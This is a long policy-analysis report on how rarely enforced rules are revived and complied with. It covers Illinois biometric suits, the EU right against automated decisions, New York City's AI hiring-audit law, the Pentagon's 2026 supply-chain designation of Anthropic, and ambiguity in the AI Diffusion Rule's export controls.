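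Two weeks after *Tims*, the court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a company violated the Act every time it scanned the same person's finger without consent. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe as many as 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. The judges suggested that the legislature look at the problem, and in August 2024 Illinois amended the Act so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method. At $5,000 each, 9,500 workers could then claim at most $47.5 million. Federal trial judges at first disagreed about whether the amendment applied to suits already under way.

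Technology firms settled for large sums. Facebook paid $650 million after a judge questioned an earlier offer of $550 million. Google paid $100 million over its photo service, TikTok $92 million in a deal that also covered other privacy claims, Instagram $68.5 million and Snap $35 million. Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition search engine from pictures on the internet, did not have the cash to pay a comparable amount. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave the people suing it a 23 percent stake in the company.

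Texas had passed a similar law in 2009, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. No attorney general filed a case until February 2022, a year after the Facebook settlement in Illinois. Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled the Texas case for $1.4 billion in 2024. The Texas law went unenforced for about thirteen years, roughly twice as long as the Illinois law, although both covered the same technology. Private lawyers in Illinois, who worked for a share of the damages, probably account for much of the difference.

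### The European right against automated decisions

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a computer makes alone. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, kept the right and raised the maximum fine for violating it to 4 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Few people used the right under either law. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could argue that the rule did not apply if an employee approved the computer's result. The rule also had exceptions for contracts and consent.

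A case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, made the right much more important. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

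In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit bureau's scoring could itself count as an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection, because the bureau would deny making any decision and the lender would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated. The same reasoning could apply to companies that score job applicants or tenants for others.

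In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled for an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month contract by a mobile operator. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit assessment had used her data. Later that year Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company nearly €500,000 for not properly explaining automated rejections of credit card applications.

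### How likely a revival is

Court cases, rather than a change in a regulator's policy, revived both the Illinois law and the European right. In Illinois, face recognition and fingerprint clocks had become common, and lawyers saw that statutory damages multiplied by millions of users made a case worth bringing. In Europe, one applicant's complaint reached a court that read the law more broadly than the industry had. A firm in either place could have watched the regulator closely and still missed the revival.

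Private parties cannot sue to enforce export controls, so a company that has breached a dormant chip rule mainly has to predict what the government will do. Its situation is closer to the Texas case than the Illinois one. AI rules in hiring or lending are closer to the Illinois and European examples, especially where people can bring claims themselves.

A rough starting value for h is about 6 percent a year, based on three revivals in a combined 48 years of dormancy. The Illinois law was dormant for about 7 years, the Texas law for 13 and the European right for 28. Using this value in the worked example reduces the expected penalty to about $133,000.

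Even 6 percent is probably too high, because the estimate includes only laws that were revived. The Logan Act, a 1799 federal statute that bars private citizens from negotiating with foreign governments in disputes with the United States, has led to two indictments, the last in 1852, and no convictions. Most laws that stay dormant attract little attention, so a sample of famous revivals leaves them out. Adding three laws that each went unenforced for 30 years would lower the estimate to about 2 percent a year and the expected penalty to about $48,000.

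A large sanction can make the expected cost high even when h is low. If h is 2 percent a year, a $5 million fine has an expected cost of about $240,000, which again exceeds the cost of compliance. Companies in Illinois faced an extreme version of this problem because their potential damages grew with every user and, before the amendment, with every scan.

### Costs that need no regulator

A company can lose money over a dormant rule even if the agency never acts. Private suits are the most obvious way, but they require a law that gives people a right to sue. Contract claims don't need such a law, because a general promise to obey the law arguably covers dormant rules too. Some suppliers also agree to pay for a customer's losses from a breach. A customer that wants to leave a contract early or renegotiate the price has a reason to look for a breach that the government has ignored.

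Insurance may not cover the loss. In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court required an insurer to defend a tanning salon against a claim under the biometric law, although the salon's policy never mentioned biometrics. Insurers responded by explicitly excluding such claims from new policies. They also ask applicants about known problems, and a company that hides a deliberate breach may lose its cover.

Breaches can also be discovered when a company is being sold. The buyer's lawyers ask whether it has followed the law, partly because the buyer may inherit the liability. In 2002 the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich paid $1.76 million to settle charges over unlicensed exports of biological toxins, some of which were shipped by a business it had not yet acquired. A buyer that finds such a breach can lower its price, hold back part of the payment until the limitation period ends, or abandon the purchase.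 For a start-up whose founders expect to sell within a few years, this may be a more pressing reason to comply than any fine.

Publicly traded companies must also decide what to tell investors. American accounting standards require them to disclose a claim that nobody has brought yet only if somebody will probably bring it and there is a reasonable possibility that the company will lose. Claims over breaches of a dormant rule usually won't meet the first condition. But securities law separately requires companies to describe their material risks. Investors who lose money after the rule is revived may sue if management knew of large past breaches and described the risk as merely hypothetical.

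These costs add to the expected penalty and do not depend on h. In the worked example, a 5 percent annual chance of losing a contract worth $1 million in profit would add $50,000 to the annual cost of breach. That alone would make compliance cheaper at any revival rate above about 7 percent.

### Revival as leverage

Officials who can choose when to enforce a rule can also bargain with that choice. If the company in the worked example has breached the rule for five years and an official threatens to start enforcing it tomorrow, the company's expected fines jump to $2.5 million. It should be willing to give up anything worth less than that to keep the rule dormant, even something unrelated to the rule. An official has less leverage over a company that has complied all along.

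The threat works only if the company believes that the official can and will carry it out, and that giving in will end the matter. A company gains little by giving in if the official can make the same threat next year. This is another reason for a company to want the government to give up its claims permanently, as the Attorney General did for Apple and Google over TikTok in 2025, because an official can still threaten enforcement if the government has only promised not to enforce.

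### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, responded to a contract dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, by using a rarely exercised power under laws that let it exclude a supplier as a security risk. Anthropic had not broken a dormant rule, so this was not strictly a revival. The dispute is still a useful test of the leverage argument, because officials chose when to use the power.

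The department used two statutes. The first, Section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010 and covers suppliers to sensitive military computer systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk to include acts by "any person". Officials must normally notify a supplier before excluding it under the 2018 Act, but the U.S. Code allows an exception for urgent national security needs.

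In *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) write that there was only one publicly reported use of either statute before 2026. In September 2025, the Director of National Intelligence used the 2018 Act to bar Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, from intelligence contracts. Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of no American company that the government had ever designated.

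The military had been using Claude under a policy that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security. He said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat Anthropic as essential, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

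Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal determinations followed on 3 March.

The department's reasons came mainly from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic could change the model's behaviour during military operations, and cited its insistence on restrictions that went beyond the law. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation and that the company had become hostile in the press. Endrias and Rozenshtein accepted that a supplier's ability to restrict military uses raises a real concern about reliability, but thought the department could have addressed it by not renewing the contract.

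Two courts reached opposite results under the two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and set aside the Section 3252 designation on 27 August. She found that Anthropic could not access or alter a model once the department had deployed it, and that the government had punished the company for public criticism. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. His organization, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration's position.

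On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 Act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority held that a supplier can pose a risk under the Act without any bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old versions forever. The court also excused the lack of advance notice because Anthropic had later been able to respond and had not changed the Secretary's mind. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

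The two courts' accounts of the motive suggest different kinds of leverage. The Washington majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, reasoning that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. This resembles the bargaining described above, in which officials hold a power in reserve and use it when a company will not concede. Lin thought the department wanted to make an example of a critic, which would put pressure mostly on other companies. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

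Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the threat and went to court. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though Lin's March order limited the immediate damage.

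There is less evidence about the effect on other developers. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicted that contractors might become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. OpenAI announced a classified contract the day after Hegseth's announcement and said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Endrias and Rozenshtein noted a debate over whether its published terms amounted to much more than "all lawful use". The timing alone cannot show whether the threat against Anthropic affected what OpenAI accepted.

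Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. She read the 2018 Act as covering deceptive and subversive acts, which would exclude a restriction that a supplier states openly in its contract. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, officials will no longer be able to use the 2018 Act to threaten suppliers that openly refuse a contract term.

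## Compliance when nobody checks

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-measured example of a lightly enforced AI rule. It covers software that screens job applicants and employees seeking promotion, and the city mostly waits for complaints before it investigates. Researchers and state auditors have examined how employers responded. Few employers had published the documents the law requires, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

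### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, after two delays.

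The bias audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. Its main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In an example from the city's rules, a tool advances 44 percent of Black applicants and 52 percent of white applicants, a ratio of about 0.84. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool that scores 0.5 if the employer publishes the figure. Other discrimination laws still apply.

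A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost $500 to $1,500 each. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used one unaudited tool daily for a year could owe between about $182,000 and $546,500. Failing to give required notices adds to the total. If an audit cost $20,000, skipping it would save money on average unless the chance of paying the maximum fine was above about 4 percent.

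An employer's chance of being caught breaking New York City's law on automated hiring tools depends heavily on complaints. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites the public to report employers that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or the required notices. But applicants who never receive a notice usually don't know that software scored them, so the people with the strongest grounds for complaint are the least likely to complain. The law also gives them no new right to sue, although it preserves any they have under other laws.

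### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a determined job seeker could find the documents. They drew most of their sample from employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, and added leading internship providers and employers already known to have posted audits. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked what the students found and removed documents unrelated to the law.

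| Employers | Number searched | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents in a form the researchers judged compliant. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent privately to applicants. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, and enforcement had begun only about four months earlier. These limits make the counts a poor estimate for the whole city, but they don't explain why audits were so scarce, since employers had to post those online.

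The documents were also hard to find. Students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and some mistook diversity reports or privacy notices for bias audits. One employer prefaced its published audit with a long explanation of why its tool was not covered.

### Null compliance

Researchers can count the employers that comply openly, but they don't know how many should, because nobody outside a company knows whether the law covers it. Wright and colleagues therefore reject reading the table as a compliance rate of 5 percent. They use the term null compliance for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a firm is breaking a rule or is not covered by it.

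The uncertainty comes largely from the city's definition of a covered tool. The software must produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and the employer must use that output in one of three ways:

- It relies on the output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other factor.
- It lets the output overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

An employer that gives a résumé score and an interview equal weight may therefore be exempt, while a competitor that gives the score slightly more weight than the interview is covered. The difference is in each company's internal procedure, which applicants can't see.

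The researchers listed seven situations that could explain a missing document. Under the law's text, some are breaches and some are not.

| What the employer may be doing | Is it breaking the law? |
| --- | --- |
| Using no such tool | No |
| Using one without knowing about the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| Using one that it has decided is exempt | Only if that decision is wrong |
| Still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
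| Keeping a completed audit private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| Sending notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| Posting documents where people struggle to find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |

Consumer Reports, a consumer group, emailed employers on the researchers' behalf to check whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied audits. One company said it complied by not using automated tools for New York jobs, though it used them elsewhere. The law had changed that company's behaviour, but a search for audits would not have shown the change.

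### What the published audits may hide

The published audits looked surprisingly good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers may have been using fair tools, but they also had a reason to withhold bad results. A low ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and the damages might be far larger than the city's fine. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that breaking Local Law 144 was safer than publishing a bad result.

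There is some direct evidence that employers withheld results. One employer posted an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two areas, then removed it from its website. Auditors told the same research group that some clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. They also said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths test.

The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because small samples give unreliable ratios. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, and an auditor could lawfully omit it because they make up only 17 of more than 2,500 applicants. In the real audits, employers left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

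For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023 and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and tool vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

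Sixteen people are too few to show how common these problems are, and auditors stand to gain from a broader law. Some of the researchers had also taken part in the public consultation on the rules. But the city's notice of the final rules supports part of this account. It records that the department changed the definition "to ensure greater focus" after comments from employers, law firms, vendors and advocacy groups.

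### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement had examined 32 companies with published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data used and how companies posted the results.

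The figure of 17 is a count of potential violations, so it does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample also came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of companies with published audits. It therefore left out every employer that had posted no audit, the group most likely to include serious violators.

Complaints were unlikely to fill that gap. When state auditors phoned the city's 311 information line to complain about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department had not looked into why it received so few complaints.

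The department's commissioner at the time explained to the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, described an "education-first approach" and noted that complaints had been few. The department later told the state auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because an agency that relies on complaints and publicly posted audits is unlikely to find such evidence.

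Wright and colleagues wrote that the existing law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the state auditors concluded that it could act without a complaint and rarely did. The auditors' reading fits the text better, since nothing in the law makes enforcement depend on a complaint.

### What the city has done since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. So even if the department had kept every promise, the part of the problem caused by null compliance would have remained.

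A new mayor and commissioner have since made the agency more aggressive. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in early 2026. In *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), he told the Council in May that the agency had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, its highest ever. He listed settlements with delivery apps, restaurant franchisees and other businesses, but did not mention Local Law 144.

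Hiring tools may get more attention. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws. A month later, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and prepare for an investigation. Neither account describes a case under the law, but employers have reason to put the chance of renewed enforcement higher than they did in 2025.

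The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees. A bill from Council Member Julie Won would create an AI oversight office inside the department to receive complaints, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

### California's disclosure laws

Compliance with California's bot law is also hard to check. Since July 2019, the law has prohibited using an automated account to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A researcher could count unlabelled accounts that look automated, but could not tell which ones break the law, because an undisclosed bot is illegal only if its operator intends to mislead. The law also sets no fine, so the state would have to rely on its general law against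 unfair business practices.

Compliance with the training-data law, which took effect in January 2026, is easier to check. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a summary of the data they used, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Anyone can see whether a known developer has posted a summary, though almost nobody outside the company can tell if it is complete. The law has no penalty clause, but Elon Musk's xAI still sued to block it days before it took effect, arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

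Compliance is much easier to measure when the covered companies are known, as a study of a California privacy law shows. From January 2020, the California Consumer Privacy Act gave people a right to stop companies selling their data, but the attorney general could not enforce it until July. Consumer Reports tested compliance that spring by asking 543 volunteers to send opt-out requests to 214 data brokers on a state register (*California Consumer Privacy Act*, 2020). At least 24 of the brokers lacked the required "Do Not Sell" link on their home page. These companies had registered as sellers of personal data, so a missing link was much stronger evidence of a breach than a missing bias audit is in New York. The same method would work for any AI rule that came with a register of the companies it covered.

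### The Harrington paradox

Some employers posted audits even though the city was unlikely to catch them if they didn't. Economists noticed a similar puzzle in pollution control, where American regulators rarely inspected most plants and rarely fined the violators they found, yet plants seemed to comply most of the time. This became known as the Harrington paradox, after the economist Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988).

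In Harrington's model, the regulator divides firms into a trusted group and a watched group. It seldom inspects trusted firms and does not fine them, but it moves any violator it finds into the watched group, where it inspects firms often and fines violators. A watched firm that passes an inspection can return to the trusted group. Complying therefore lets a watched firm avoid a fine this year and gives it a chance of less scrutiny in later years.

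Suppose compliance costs $200,000 a year. The regulator inspects 10 percent of trusted firms and 50 percent of watched firms each year, and a watched firm that passes becomes trusted again. If the firm values a cost next year at 90 percent of the same cost today, it should comply while watched whenever its expected fine is above about $59,000 a year. If it considered only one year, the expected fine would have to be $200,000. But the firm would stop complying once it was trusted again, so in the long run it would comply in only about one year in six. With these numbers, the threat makes small fines more effective but doesn't produce the high compliance that the paradox describes.

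Others have explained the paradox through reputation and bargaining. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward studied American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds the following year. Most of the effect came from mills that had not been fined but had learned the regulator was serious. Heyes and Rickman argue in *Regulatory Dealing* (1999) that a regulator may tolerate a firm's breaches in one area in return for compliance in another.

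The paradox may also be partly an illusion. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) used Norwegian inspection records to show that minor violations were common and regulators treated them leniently. Serious violations were rarer, and firms that committed them faced a credible threat of harsh punishment. This is roughly what Becker's model of expected penalties predicts, and the paradox appears only when both kinds of violation are counted together.

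New York City gave employers little reason to fear being put on a watch list or to expect that a competitor would be punished. Its regulator issues almost no fines, so it has no reputation for enforcement that another fine could strengthen. Employers who complied anyway may have been cautious or wanted to look responsible. Some may not have been covered by the law, since auditors also market their services to firms that don't need them.

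### Experiments with weak sanctions

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of a legal duty from the effect of its penalty. Most use a public goods game, in which each player receives money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by keeping the money and sharing in what others contribute.

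Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance When Legal Sanctions Are Non-deterrent*, tested a law requiring players to contribute in a public goods game. When the fine was large enough to make contributing the profitable choice, almost everyone complied. A mild law, with a fine too small to do that, had little effect when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions rose substantially when the players had voted for it themselves. A vote in favour was a sign that others were likely to cooperate, and many people cooperate if they expect others to do so.

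In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (2008), Galbiati and Vertova changed the stated minimum contribution while holding the financial incentives constant. Players contributed more when the minimum was higher, although keeping their money remained the most profitable choice. The minimum alone therefore affected behaviour, partly by changing what players expected of each other. But contributions declined over repeated rounds. An unexpected increase in the minimum raised them temporarily, and an unexpected reduction did not change the downward trend.

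These results suggest that a new AI duty could change behaviour at first and then lose its influence if nobody enforces it. But the players were individuals risking small sums, whereas a company has lawyers, shareholders and competitors. Players in these games also learn how much their group has contributed, which encourages them to cooperate when others do. Employers in New York lack that information because of null compliance: they can't tell whether a competitor without a posted audit is breaking the law or exempt from it.

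### Symbolic fines for not voting

Several Swiss cantons once required citizens to vote, but the fines for not voting were so small that they were mostly symbolic. In *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?*, Funk (2007) used this setting to study compliance outside the laboratory, comparing turnout before and after cantons abolished the duty. Turnout fell significantly, even though abolition saved non-voters almost nothing. Funk argues that the law had expressed a social norm, which repeal weakened. But cantons may have abolished the duty because the norm was already fading, in which case the estimate overstates the law's effect.

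People also follow norms partly because others are watching. When Swiss cantons introduced postal voting, voting became easier but overall turnout hardly changed. Funk (2010) found in *Social Incentives and Voter Turnout* that turnout tended to fall in small communities, where neighbours could no longer see who voted. As with postal voting, few people would notice if a company using hiring software ignored its duty.

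Habit does not seem to keep people complying for long after a duty ends. *Compulsory Voting, Habit Formation, and Political Participation* (Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid, 2018) found that compulsory voting in the Swiss canton of Vaud raised turnout in federal referendums by about 30 percentage points, but the effect disappeared soon after the canton abolished the requirement. Companies may keep complying for longer, because their compliance staff and written procedures stay in place until someone decides to remove them.

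### The EPA's relaxed enforcement in 2020

The closest large-scale test of a non-enforcement policy is one that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 26 March 2020 the EPA announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, testing and reporting if it agreed that the pandemic had caused the lapse. The policy applied from 13 March to 31 August. Companies still had to obey their emission limits and document why they had missed a duty. The Associated Press, in *Thousands allowed to bypass environmental rules in pandemic* (2020), counted more than 3,000 occasions on which regulators, mostly state ones, let companies and public facilities skip monitoring or other duties.

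In *The Effects of Increased Pollution on COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*, Persico and Johnson (2021) treated the announcement as a natural experiment. They compared counties with many industrial sites reporting toxic releases to counties with few, before and after the policy. Counties with few sites served as the control group because relaxed enforcement should have affected them less. Air pollution rose by about 12 percent in the more industrial counties relative to the others. They also linked the policy to a 53 percent increase in Covid-19 cases and an 11 percent increase in deaths.

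There are good reasons to doubt that the policy caused all of this. It came just as states were closing businesses and people were staying home, and industrial counties may have fared differently in the pandemic for reasons unrelated to the policy. The very large increase in cases adds to this doubt. Many counties also have no fine-particle monitor, so the comparison covers only part of the country. The estimate may, however, be too low if traffic fell more in industrial counties, because that would have reduced their pollution.

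It is also unclear how the policy would have raised emissions so quickly, since it left the limits in place. Plants may have polluted more because they expected nobody to look at the missing data, or because they took the announcement as a sign of general leniency. The results fit both explanations, and county-level pollution data cannot show which plants changed their behaviour or why. The study suggests that firms respond to an official promise not to enforce, but it is poor evidence of how strongly they respond.

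Other research supports the more general point that behaviour changes when measurement stops. Many American air monitors used to run only one day in six, on a schedule the EPA published. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Zou used satellite data to show that air quality was worse on days when those monitors were off.

### Duties that outsiders cannot see

Third parties can measure pollution but not most AI breaches. A satellite detects smoke whether or not a plant files its reports. No comparable instrument shows whether an employer weighted a score at 40 percent or 60 percent in a decision, or whether a developer left a data source out of its summary. If pollution rises when monitors are off, firms have at least as much opportunity to neglect AI duties that outsiders can never observe. The Cornell-led researchers could not test this in New York, because they did not know which employers used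 covered tools before or after the law.

Independent audits are the usual remedy, but their reliability depends on who pays the auditor. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. In an experiment there, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

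New York's employers choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. The city bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, but an auditor may still want to please the employer in order to be hired again next year. Assigning auditors at random would reduce that incentive in audits of covered employers, but it wouldn't help with employers that wrongly declare themselves exempt, because no auditor would visit them. To find those employers, the city would have to make every employer that uses hiring software register it, including those that believe they are exempt, and then check some of the exemption claims.

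## The AI Diffusion Rule, in force and unenforced from 2025 to 2026

Exporters were sometimes unsure whether they were themselves breaking the law under the AI Diffusion Rule, whereas in New York it was outsiders who could not tell which employers were breaking the hiring law. The rule had absorbed an older licence requirement that kept advanced chips from Chinese companies wherever they operated. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, it did not explain whether the older requirement had lapsed too, and it took more than a year to answer that question.

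### What the rule required

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in the last week of the Biden administration. Until then, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to China and other countries that BIS considered risky, but mostly not elsewhere. The rule extended the licence requirement to every country, with exceptions and quotas to let much of the trade continue.

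The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes still could not buy them. The rule capped how much computing power each country in the middle tier could import. That tier had more than 120 countries, from Southeast Asia to Latin America and parts of Europe, according to an investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

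BIS measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A middle-tier country could import up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small orders did not count towards the cap. A data centre operator could apply to become a "validated end user", which let it import more if it accepted security requirements and limits on where it put its chips.

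The rule also created the first US export control on model weights. Sending the weights of a closed model to most countries would have required a licence if training had used at least 10^26 computing operations. Models whose weights anyone could download were exempt.

### The announcement of May 2025

Commerce announced its non-enforcement policy on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) says that BIS planned to formally rescind the rule in the Federal Register and issue a replacement at a later date.

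BIS argued that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that sells data on trade risks. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* reports that allied governments and American AI companies had also objected, arguing that the rule could weaken competitiveness and hold back innovation.

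BIS released three guidance documents with the announcement that were much stricter in tone. Kharon interpreted them as a narrower focus on China that would require exporters to check whether their customers had hidden Chinese owners. In one document, BIS warned that certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, had probably been made in breach of US export controls, so companies using them might also be breaking the law. Exporters therefore had some reason to think that the relief would not extend to Chinese buyers.

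### How an older duty became uncertain

The confusion arose in four steps:

1. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The buyer's own location made no difference. This duty was in § 744.23 of the export regulations, which deals with particular uses and buyers.
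2. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule added a licence requirement for every country to § 742.6. For the most powerful chips, BIS moved the 2023 duty into that worldwide requirement.
3. In May 2025, Commerce announced that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The 2023 duty for those chips now existed only in a paragraph that the rule had written.
4. On 31 May 2026, BIS told exporters that the 2023 duty still applied and that its non-enforcement policy had never covered it.

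Suppose that in September 2025 a server maker received an order for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its most advanced, from the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese internet company. A year earlier, the seller would have needed a licence because the buyer's owner was Chinese. Section 742.6 of the export regulations still required a licence, but the Commerce Department had promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had put that requirement there.

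The seller could read that promise broadly, to mean that BIS had stopped enforcing the whole paragraph and nobody would act against an unlicensed sale to the subsidiary. It could also read it narrowly, to mean that BIS had stopped enforcing only the licence requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule added for buyers without a Chinese parent. Exporters would then have to treat the same paragraph as enforced for some customers and not others, which the announcement had not told them to do. The law firm Crowell & Moring later attributed the trade community's uncertainty to this omission.

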